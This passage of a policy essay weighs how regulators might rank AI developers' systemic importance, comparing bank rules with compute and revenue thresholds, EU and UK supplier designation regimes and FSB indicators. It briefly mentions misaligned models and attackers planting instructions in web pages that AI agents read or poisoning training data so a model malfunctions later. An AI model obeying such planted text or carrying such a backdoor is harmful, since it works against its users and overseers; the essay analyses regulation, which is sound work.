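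So a thriving company can cause this harm, and success may increase it, since a popular developer has more users and more money to train stronger models. More shareholder capital would do little to prevent it, so the developer would need other kinds of duties. A profitable bank can also do harm, for example by laundering money, but the Basel score doesn't count that. Bank regulators can leave it out because other laws deal with it. An AI score that left out misuse would be simpler but would miss much of what worries people about frontier AI.

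This also means that a single impact score for AI developers would have to combine four different losses. If a company has enormous debts and a mediocre model, its bankruptcy might do more damage than any other developer's, while the theft of its model would be among the least worrying. It would be better to estimate the impact of each event separately before combining them, so that readers can see which event put a developer at the top of the ranking.

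### When capability raises both impact and probability

The Federal Reserve's formula assumes that two banks with the same capital ratio are equally likely to fail, however important they are. This makes it easy to separate the impact of a failure from its probability. The assumption is doubtful for AI, because a more capable model could let a criminal do more damage and also make the criminal more likely to succeed.

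Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's current model has a 1% chance each year of helping someone cause $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. The next model has a 2% chance each year of helping someone cause $20 billion of damage. The expected loss quadruples to $400 million a year, although the impact only doubles.

To get back to $100 million, the developer has to bring the chance down to 0.5%. A regulator could set that target from the impact alone, but would need to know how capability affects the probability to work out how much effort the target will take. The developer now has to cut the chance to a quarter of its current 2%. A regulator who assumed it was still 1% would expect a halving to be enough.

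Greater capability can also lower the probability of a failure. A more capable model might be better at recognizing misuse, and its revenue might make the developer less likely to go bankrupt. But it is probably also a more attractive target for thieves. Capability's effect on the probability depends on the event, which is another reason to treat the four separately.

Banking has a milder version of this problem. The Federal Reserve counts short-term funding as a sign of impact, because a bank that suddenly loses it may have to sell assets quickly, which lowers prices for everyone. Passmore and von Hafften count the same funding toward the probability of failure. Both are reasonable, since a bank that depends on lenders who can leave quickly is more likely to fail and its failure does more damage.

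Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes separate measures for AI. One is an estimate of how much harm a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from what its developers intended) could spread:

**Effective Compute-at-Risk = training compute × autonomy × reach**

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems of the day. A model with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 would count for a tenth of its training compute. A second measure, the Alignment Robustness Score, is closer to a measure of probability. It rates how consistently a model behaves safely when people try to trick it or when it works on long tasks. A developer would face tighter controls if the weighted compute were high or the robustness score were low.

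Mehta also proposes a tier for "Systemically Important AI Institutions", companies whose failure or compromise would have serious consequences for the AI ecosystem. Compromise includes theft and tampering, which the bank concept mostly leaves out. Mehta starts with the systems that developers use internally, and so says less about customers who lose a service.

Severity and likelihood overlap a little. Autonomy counts toward severity, but a system that works alone for days also has more chances to go wrong. Reach is a bigger problem, because a powerful model that its developer keeps in isolation has a reach near zero and would look almost harmless. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for very capable models, since a developer can quickly connect one to other systems. Theft could extend a model's reach even faster. An estimate of the harm from a theft should start from what the model could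 do under someone else's control, whatever its reach is today.

### What company safety ratings measure

Some organizations already compare AI developers by how carefully each company manages its risks. The best known of these ratings is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on six subjects: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

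Most of these subjects concern what a company does to prevent harm, which puts the index nearer to probability than to impact. It would be a poor way to identify the most important developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got some form of D. If a regulator gave the heaviest duties to the companies with the worst grades, three of the largest developers would get the lightest duties.

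The index could still be useful alongside an impact ranking. In the Federal Reserve's framework, a company's impact determines how unlikely its failure has to be, and a regulator then has to check whether the company meets that standard. For AI developers, a safety assessment would have to provide that check, as the capital ratio does for banks.

Grades for AI companies can't yet measure how likely a failure is. The Federal Reserve used 27 years of results from 50 banks to estimate that an extra 1.5 points of capital halves the chance of failure, though that record included few of the very large losses that matter most. No comparable record exists for stolen or misused AI models, so nobody knows whether a company with a C+ is half as likely to cause a disaster as one with a D, or whether the difference in grades reflects any difference in risk.

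## What goes wrong when compute or revenue alone decides who is covered?

Lawmakers have chiefly used a developer's revenue and the training compute of its largest model to decide which AI developers to cover. These numbers are easier to get than estimates of how much harm a developer could do and how likely that harm is, which lawmakers have mostly avoided making. But both numbers miss some developers that outsiders have good reason to worry about, and neither ranks the rest sensibly.

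### The thresholds in force and in Congress

Under the European Union's AI Act, a model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is treated by default as a systemic risk, although regulators can also weigh other criteria. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year, the company is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a test based on $100 million spent on training compute, but the final version uses California's revenue test.

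Two proposals in Congress could displace these state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026, soon after Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft covers subjects from workforce training to cybersecurity. It has a separate class for large frontier developers. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the act could override the state laws on frontier developers.

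On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill from the same framework, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of such rules. The federal figures in the table come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

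| Rule | Training compute | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | None | Applies since August 2025 |
| California SB 53, large developer | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, large developer | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
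| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | None | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Bill |

The sums in the federal bill are easy to misread because they are three-year totals. Revenue of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's threshold, so the spending requirement mostly determines which developers fall into that tier.

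Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Large developers would also need a public safety framework and a yearly audit. Very large ones would have to hire a licensed outside organization to keep checking whether their precautions are good enough.

All the American rules in the table apply a compute threshold first. A company that stays under 10²⁶ operations has no duties under them, however much it earns and however many people use its models.

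### What training compute leaves out

The 10²⁶ figure appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. As Ball and Ramakrishnan explain, no research had found that models become especially dangerous at that point. Supporters wanted the bill to cover the generation of models after GPT-4 and its rivals, and 10²⁶ was a rough guess at where that generation would begin.

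Evidence against the guess appeared almost at once. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller model that still beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. In a paper, Microsoft researchers put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, though that figure may be wrong. If OpenAI had trained a model of that size on 20 trillion tokens, the usual formula would give 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eighth of the American threshold. OpenAI would have needed about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

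DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is a clearer case because it published its figures. Its R1 model was among the most capable in the world in early 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training V3 therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

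Models like o1 and R1 get some of their ability from computation at the time of use. Such a model will often do better if a user gives it an hour instead of a minute to look for flaws in a program, but its training compute stays the same. In a talk, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the gain from this kind of reasoning to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. That is a developer's own claim, and the gain surely varies by task, but even a hundredfold gain would let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations match one trained with 10²⁶.

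A developer can also run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel on pieces of one task. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether such a group is less dangerous than a single large model just because each model in it took less compute to train. In another of their examples, a developer has a capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might be fairly safe alone, but a threshold applied to one model at a time would not account for what they could do together.

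These examples matter less for ranking companies than for a rule about models. OpenAI would be a frontier developer under SB 53 as soon as any one of its models passed 10²⁶ operations, so o1-mini would not have exempted the company. The gap is more serious for a company that makes only small models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept that the leading models will probably pass any threshold set today, because developers keep using more compute. The leaders are therefore likely to be covered, along with a growing number of companies no longer near the frontier.

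The worst omission in using compute alone to judge systemic importance is how widely a model is used. Suppose two developers each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. One keeps its model in the laboratory, and the other sells access to thousands of hospitals and banks. A long outage at the first developer would hurt almost nobody outside it, yet a measure based on compute would treat the two alike. An attack could also do great damage through a popular model that has no dangerous abilities of its own. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe attackers who hide instructions in web pages that AI agents read, or plant text in the training data that makes a model malfunction later.

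### Disputes about what counts as training

Compute is considered objective, but it was easier to define when developers did nearly all their training in one long run. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that this run once used about 99% of training compute. By 2025, observers thought later stages, including the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, used 10 to 20%, and many expected that share to grow.

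In a hypothetical example, a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations in the first stage of training and 1.5 × 10²⁵ in later stages. It uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to have an older model write practice problems for the new one, and loses 1 × 10²⁵ on runs that crashed and restarted from a saved copy.

The same work can fall above or below the American threshold, depending on what is counted. The first two items add up to 8.5 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. With the practice problems, the total is 10.5 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Counting the crashed runs but not the practice problems gives 9.5 × 10²⁵, just below.

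The FRONTIER Act's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. The definition does not mention compute used to generate training data or compute used in failed runs. Regulators could decide whether to count these, but different states might decide differently, leaving the same model above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

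It may become harder to decide which compute counts toward a model's total. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, a literal reading of the law would count all of its daily work as training, and almost any popular model would eventually exceed the threshold. Or a developer might use a very large model to discover a way to build models with less compute, then use that method to build a small one. The small model's abilities would depend partly on the large one's compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should count that compute toward the small model, and toward any models the small one helps design. They think such questions have too many reasonable answers for a law to settle them neatly in advance.

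### What revenue leaves out

Revenue is a better guide than compute to how many people use a developer's models, but the connection is loose at both ends.

Some developers have a lot of money but no product. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever helped found in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without releasing one. A laboratory like that could train a model worth stealing and still have no revenue. If training the model took more than 10²⁶ operations, California would treat the laboratory as a frontier developer but, because it had no revenue, not a large one, so it would not have to publish a safety plan.

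A revenue test can also rank companies highly for income that has little to do with AI. Amazon had $638 billion of revenue in 2024, well over a thousand times the threshold in SB 53, and most of it came from retail and cloud computing. If regulators ranked developers by total revenue, Amazon would be near the top whether or not its models were popular. Counting only AI revenue would be better, but it is unclear how much of an online store's sales to attribute to the model that recommends the products.

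A revenue test also leaves out people who use a model without paying, and it lags behind a developer's growth. A developer that started selling in January and had earned $3 billion by December would not count as large under California's test until the new year, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act reduces the delay by recalculating on the first day of every month.

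The next table applies the American tests to four invented developers. Revenue is for the last year, and AI spending is for the last three years.

| Invented developer | Largest training run | Revenue | AI spending | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of a popular chatbot | 3 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | $60 billion | Large | Very large |
| Private laboratory with no sales | 2 × 10²⁶ | $0 | $12 billion | Frontier, not large | Frontier, not large |
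| Retailer with one model for its warehouses | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $300 billion | $1.5 billion | Large | Large |
| Seller of small models to most hospitals | 4 × 10²⁵ | $2 billion | $3 billion | None | None |

Both sets of rules give heavier duties to the retailer than to the private laboratory, which has the stronger model and has spent eight times as much on AI. Neither covers the company whose sudden closure would probably hurt the most people.

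### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for looking at the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep a money test but base it on what a company spends on AI research. They compare two ways that American law handles risky products. Drug regulators approve each drug, and once a drug has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous. Financial regulators often supervise the company, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks because AI products change constantly.

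Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The amount is illustrative. They say lawmakers could instead count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a compute test.

The $1 billion annual spending trigger corrects both of revenue's main faults. The private laboratory in the table spent $12 billion in three years, so it must have passed $1 billion in at least one of them, while the retailer's sales of clothes and furniture would not count. Because the trigger includes planned spending, a new laboratory would come under the rules before it had finished its first big model. Lawmakers would also have fewer changes to track, since the list of companies that spend this much changes more slowly than the list of leading models. In July 2025,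 Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten.

Focusing on the company also avoids having to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. The FRONTIER Act requires a report for each new or "substantially modified" model, and the official in charge would have 180 days to write criteria for "substantially." Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report regularly on what they have learned about all their models, and before any big decision that could greatly increase risk. Developers could then decide for themselves when a changed model counts as a new one.

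They reject the more direct approach of covering companies whose models show dangerous abilities, partly because experts disagree about how to recognize such abilities. That approach would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since they could stay outside the law by not finding any.

The FRONTIER Act bases coverage partly on research spending. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said that tying coverage to research spending would keep the rules on a handful of companies and off startups. But the bill also requires revenue, so a laboratory with no sales would again escape coverage. The revenue condition is hard to justify as protection for startups, because a company that can spend $1 billion on AI in three years is not a small business that needs protection from paperwork.

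Some companies can do harm without spending much. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that dangerous abilities might spread to developers well behind the frontier, and admit that they don't have a very good answer for those developers. But they say a special regime for the leaders would still be necessary, because the newest models will bring risks that older ones don't.

Their trigger is also weak for a systemic ranking because research spending does not measure how widely an AI system is used. Yet they argue that a widely used system could pose risks like those of a large financial institution. The small-model company in the invented table would be equally important to hospitals whether its research spending was just above or just below $1 billion a year. A separate draft law by Ball comes closer to measuring use because it includes a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged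 over 12 months.

### The California Report's comparison

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three senior researchers for advice on regulating AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible thresholds into four types and compares them by when the relevant number becomes known, how easily a company can measure it and whether an outsider can check it.

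| What the threshold looks at | Example | When the number is known | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | At any time | Small companies can build influential models |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Before training | It is a poor guide to risk and ignores use |
| The model itself | Results on a test of finding software flaws | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
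| The model's impact | Number of business users | After release | Developers may not know, especially if anyone can download the model |

Bommasani and colleagues mainly advise choosing the type of measure that fits the rule's purpose. A rule to protect startups can be based on company size, and a rule against misuse on what a model can do. If lawmakers are worried about large-scale disruption from a widely adopted technology, Bommasani and colleagues recommend a measure of impact. The EU already does this for social networks and search engines, which face stricter rules once they have 45 million monthly users there.

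Systemic importance in the banking sense belongs to that last group. Nobody can count a model's users until it is released, and by then it is too late to require better security during training. An impact threshold would suit an outage or a bankruptcy, but it would not address the theft of an unreleased model.

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should not use training compute alone. Besides the problems with reasoning and synthetic training data, they noted that models for different media need very different amounts of compute, so the number of operations is not directly comparable between a text model and a video model. They were also wary of ordinary measures of company size. DeepSeek had shown how much a small company could do, and a size test might catch huge firms in other industries that were only trying AI out.

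That second warning conflicts less than it seems to with the proposal Ball and Ramakrishnan published a few weeks later, which uses spending on AI research as its measure. Bommasani and colleagues object to measures that take no account of the AI industry, such as the number of employees, whereas spending on AI research is specific to it. This measure deals with the case of the retailer well enough, though it might still miss another developer like DeepSeek.

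California's legislature followed the report's advice only in part. In SB 53 it added a second measure to compute, but it chose total revenue, the kind of general business measure the report had warned about.

### Why a simple threshold is still useful

Training compute has advantages for a regulator with a small staff. A developer has to plan and pay for its computing power, so it can estimate the total before training starts. Methods for measuring compute are fairly well established, and the company that runs the data center may be able to confirm the figure. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made this case in 2024, before reasoning models appeared. They proposed that regulators use compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and use better evidence to decide what the developers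 must do. Bommasani and colleagues reached nearly the same view a year later, when the weaknesses of compute were much better known.

The disputes over counting are also less damaging than they sound. If a developer uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations in its main training run, it is above the American threshold whether or not it counts failed runs and practice problems. The definitions matter only for models near the threshold, and a regulator who is only deciding whom to send a questionnaire can tolerate a few mistakes about those.

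Bank regulators use simple numbers in this way too, as the Basel Committee does with total exposures. In the United States, a bank with at least $250 billion of assets comes under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. Total assets are a crude measure of systemic importance, but a large bank is unlikely to escape notice.

Missing an important developer is much worse than including a harmless one, because nobody examines the missed developer, while the harmless one only has to fill in some forms. Regulators should therefore set the compute or revenue threshold low and have another way to bring in companies that fall below it, as bank supervisors do when they add a bank to the Basel sample.

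The FRONTIER Act would let the official in charge raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. The bill requires the official to review its thresholds at least every two years and take account of improvements in the efficiency of software and chips. But as developers learn to do more with less compute, models below the threshold will become more capable, and a regulator might sensibly want to lower it.

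## How do regulators already assess technology suppliers for systemic importance?

Financial regulators in Europe already single out technology suppliers according to how heavily banks and insurers depend on them. Compute and revenue don't measure this dependence well. The EU and the UK each have a law for designating such suppliers, and the EU's AI Act has separate criteria for AI models. All three laws lead to a yes-or-no decision rather than a score or ranking.

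### The EU's tests for suppliers to finance

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU law meant to keep financial firms running when their technology fails. It allows the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets to designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets out how they choose suppliers in two steps, starting with a set of numerical tests.

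| What the authorities measure | Minimum to pass |
|---|---|
| Share of the firms in one category, such as banks or insurers, that use the supplier for critical or important functions | 10% |
| Those firms' share of the category's assets | 10% |
| Systemically important banks among the customers | One global bank, three national ones, or one national bank with a score above 3,000 |
| Other systemic firms among the customers | One clearing house, trading venue, securities depository or trade repository, or three firms of other kinds |
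| Share of the firms in one category that have no alternative supplier, or would find it very hard to switch | 10% |

A supplier has to pass all five tests. Unlike in the Basel average, a very high result on one cannot make up for failing another.

Suppose an AI developer's model handles claims for 150 of the 1,000 insurers in a market. Those insurers hold 40% of the industry's assets, and the developer also serves a global bank and a clearing house, so it easily passes the first four tests. But if only 90 of the insurers would struggle to replace the model, and its other customers could switch easily, the developer fails the last test. Its share there is 9%, because the percentage is of all insurers, including those that never bought the model. A supplier with just over 10% of a market can therefore pass only if nearly all of its customers would struggle to replace it.

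The test for important banks uses existing composite scores. The EU identifies its global banks with the Basel method, and the national score is also a weighted average of shares, so a bank that scores 3,000 accounts for about 30% of its country's totals, on average. Regulators have thus already used composite scores to find important suppliers, though they scored the suppliers' customers rather than the suppliers.

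In the second step, the authorities judge how badly customers would suffer if the service stopped, whether those customers depend on each other, and how essential the service is to them. They also consider the supplier's subcontractors and whether real alternatives exist. This step has no weights or minimum figures.

The authorities don't need to rank suppliers because every designated supplier comes under the same oversight framework. The Basel Committee needs a finer scale because a bank's surcharge rises with its score. An AI law with a single set of duties for the most important developers could also designate them without ranking them.

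DORA's most useful feature for AI may be that its data comes from the suppliers' customers. The authorities started from registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) from ESMA, the securities markets authority among the three. Developers may not know who uses their models, as Bommasani and colleagues warned, but a bank knows which of its own systems would stop working without a given supplier. However, financial firms keep these registers because the law requires it, and most other industries have nothing similar.

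### The first list, and how an AI developer could join it

On November 18, 2025, the three authorities published their first list, which has 19 suppliers. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data center operators, telecommunications companies and financial technology specialists, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also lists Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP.

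OpenAI and Anthropic were not on that list. Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which all train AI models, were listed mainly as cloud companies, and nobody had to decide whether their models alone would have qualified them.

A developer might be added to a later list even if it sells nothing directly to banks. Many companies use a developer's models through a cloud provider, which makes the developer a subcontractor. Under the European Commission's regulation, the authorities should assess subcontractors too. Whether this works depends on how fully banks record their suppliers' subcontractors.

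### The UK leaves the decision to the Treasury

The UK has a similar regime for critical third parties, but it doesn't use a numerical formula. According to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the legal test is whether the Treasury thinks that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of financial firms that use them. The law doesn't specify how to weigh these factors, and neither directly covers how easily customers could switch suppliers.

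A case usually starts with a recommendation from the Bank of England and the two other financial regulators. The supplier then normally has about three months to respond, and the Treasury expects to decide within another three. Parliament does not vote on the result. The regulators can later recommend removing a supplier from the list.

This would let the Treasury designate an AI developer without waiting for anyone to rewrite a formula, which helps because the industry changes fast. But unlike a bank with a Basel score, a supplier can't work out how close it is to being designated, and outsiders can't easily check why the Treasury chose one company over another.

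The UK's first four critical third party designations took effect on July 13, 2026, and covered the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Earlier that year, Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended using the designation power for AI providers as well as cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added five suppliers in November, bringing the total to nine. The five include BlackRock and Bloomberg, neither of which is a frontier AI developer.

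The committee's case has probably become stronger since. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of the systems that matter most to financial firms (reported in Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). That figure alone does not identify a critical developer, because the AI could come from many suppliers or only a few, and "AI" in such surveys can include fairly ordinary fraud-detection software.

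Both regimes count only harm to finance. The UK regulators oversee only the services that a designated company provides to the financial sector, even if hospitals or power companies use the same ones. If the invented company that sells small AI models to most hospitals had no financial customers, it would fail every numerical test under DORA, and the Treasury would have no grounds to designate it. The method could be extended to other industries, but someone would have to decide how much a day without hospital software matters compared with a day without card payments.

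### The Financial Stability Board's indicators

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) also sets out indicators that regulators could use to monitor financial firms' dependence on AI. It groups them by what they would help to assess, and the table gives some of them.

| What regulators would assess | Possible indicators |
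|---|---|
| Criticality: how badly a financial firm would suffer if the service failed | Registers of critical AI services; AI suppliers named in banks' plans for their own failure |
| Concentration: how many firms rely on the same few suppliers | Number of critical services that depend on one supplier or on closely connected ones; suppliers' market shares |
| Substitutability: how easily firms could switch | Cost and time of switching; number of competing suppliers; relative price and performance |
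| Systemic importance | Number of systemically important financial firms that use outside AI for critical operations; share of the sector's assets held by firms that do |

The FSB gives no weights or formula and doesn't rank suppliers. It also has no power to designate them, since its decisions do not bind its members. It hints at how the measurements fit together by saying that no single one of these features necessarily creates a systemic risk, but that they could in combination when a service fails. A service that every bank uses poses little danger if the banks can replace it quickly. This approach is closer to DORA's tests than to the Basel average.

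Regulators are a long way from having the numbers needed to score AI developers. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Fewer than half collected data on AI every year, and none collected it more often. The few that tried to measure criticality tended to rely on financial firms' own ratings, and the FSB found little evidence that anyone was studying substitutability in depth.

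Even the basic counts are hard to compare. When banks modify an outside developer's model, some report the result as a third-party model and others as their own. A developer could therefore look more or less important depending on how its customers classify the modified models.

The best public data came from the UK. By 2024, outside suppliers had implemented 33% of AI uses in British finance, up from 17% two years earlier. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those that firms named, up from 18%. But firms rated only about 16% of the uses from outside suppliers as highly material. The later figure of 53% is consistent with this because it is a share of important systems, not of outside AI. A developer's share of all AI uses could still be a poor guide to its share of the important ones.

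Substitutability may be the hardest criterion to measure. The FSB suggests using public rankings of AI models to compare price and performance. These can show that a rival model is as good and as cheap, but a bank that has tested and approved one model for a sensitive task might need months to approve another. Estimates of switching time would be a better measure, although a firm that has never switched can mostly only guess how long it would take.

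Outages offer more direct evidence. The FSB cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found links between ChatGPT interruptions and changes in stock trading, including trading volume. An outage shows what people do when they have no warning and no time to find a replacement. But an outage of a few hours is much milder than a developer's permanent closure, and it doesn't show what users who can wait for the service to return would do if it were gone for good.

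### Andrew Bailey's warning about cyberattacks

In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about frontier AI. The most immediate worry was cyberattacks. Bailey asked governments to take steps toward the safe release and use of AI models, and asked financial firms to ensure that they and their critical suppliers could recover from an attack (Financial Stability Board, *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models*, 2026).

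The letter connects this worry to the one behind DORA. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* quotes Bailey as saying that dependence on "highly concentrated third-party service providers" makes a system-wide disruption more likely. Firms should prepare for several of these providers to fail at the same time and be able to rebuild important systems from scratch. The Record adds that widespread exploitation of newly disclosed software flaws had not yet been observed.

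Bailey proposed no criteria for identifying particular developers, and the DORA tests would be little help in finding the ones that this warning concerns. The tests rely on contracts, which show who would suffer if a service stopped but not who could be attacked with it. Suppose criminals use a developer's model to break into a cloud company that serves hundreds of banks. Regulators already know the cloud company is a critical supplier, but the developer may have no banks as customers, in which case its shares under DORA are all zero.

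### The AI Act's list of criteria

The AI Act comes closer to covering that second kind of harm. In the Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale harm from the most capable models, for example to public safety, rather than harm from a supplier's failure. The term applies to models, so having a model that meets the criteria does not make a developer systemically important in the banking sense.

The European Commission can designate a model below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations using the criteria in Annex XIII. The first four, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the types of input and output, such as text. The others, in the version adopted in 2024, are the model's capabilities, its reach among businesses and its number of registered end users. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives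 it a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

The annex gives no weights or formula for combining its criteria. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for an "overall assessment". The European Commission has said, in a preliminary answer about AI agents, that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so a single criterion can apparently determine the outcome.

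The first three criteria on this list largely repeat each other, because training compute follows from the number of parameters and the amount of training text. If the Commission turned the list into a score and gave all seven criteria equal weight, the scale of training would make up close to half of the score and the two measures of use less than a third.

The European Commission doesn't appear to have used Annex XIII to designate any model below the compute threshold. According to its *Article 52* page, the Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, and a developer can ask for a designation to be reassessed after six months. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had moved further rules on the designation criteria down its list of priorities. Its AI Office gained the power to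 enforce the Act's rules on these models only in August, and sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Until the Commission decides a case and explains its decision, developers can only guess how many users a model below the threshold would need to be designated.

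## Which indicators could measure an AI developer's systemic importance?

Each of the five Basel categories has a rough counterpart for AI developers. In late 2026, the easiest figures to find measure size, which is a weak guide to how much others depend on a developer. Very few people have measured how long customers would take to replace a developer's models, though this probably matters most if the developer suddenly closes. No Basel category covers the harm someone could do with a stolen or misused model.

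The table gives a hypothetical set of indicators, which no authority uses.

| Category | What it stands for at a bank | Possible indicators for an AI developer | How they could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How much business other banks would have to take over | Computing power that serves customers; AI spending; active users | A large developer may be easy to replace |
| Interconnectedness | Contracts that spread losses to other firms | Products built on its models; debts and purchase commitments | A count of customers includes trivial uses |
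| Substitutability | How easily customers could go elsewhere | Time and cost of moving to another developer's model | Customers who have never switched have to guess |
| Complexity | How hard the bank is to wind down | AI agents that act without approval; their access to customers' systems | Some permissions are far more dangerous than others |
| Cross-border activity | How much harm would reach other countries | Users and business customers abroad | Revenue undercounts people who pay little or nothing |

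### Size and the trouble with counting it

For an AI developer, size could mean the computing power it uses to answer customers' requests. If a developer that handles 30% of the world's requests closed, its rivals would have to handle 43% more requests (30 ÷ 70). They could eventually rent its data centers, but until then some customers would have to wait.

Supply contracts give only a rough idea of this capacity. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity and with Google and Broadcom for another five, as well as access to SpaceX's chips. Most of this capacity is for the future, and Anthropic can use it to train models as well as to serve customers.

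Revenue is easier to find but hard to compare. When a customer buys $1 of AI through a cloud company, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own cut of about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group. With equal sales through cloud companies, Anthropic would therefore report about five times as much revenue from them as OpenAI. A regulator would have to impose one accounting rule before calculating each developer's share.

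User counts also need a definition of "user". In June 2026, Anthropic described its model Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The model had been out for three days, so the figure presumably includes everyone with access to it. Gizmodo later reported that, in data on 70,000 businesses collected by the financial technology company Ramp, Fable 5 brought in only 11% of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, far less than the older and cheaper Opus 4.8. Active use is therefore a better indicator than access, and a developer's best model may not be the one customers would miss most.

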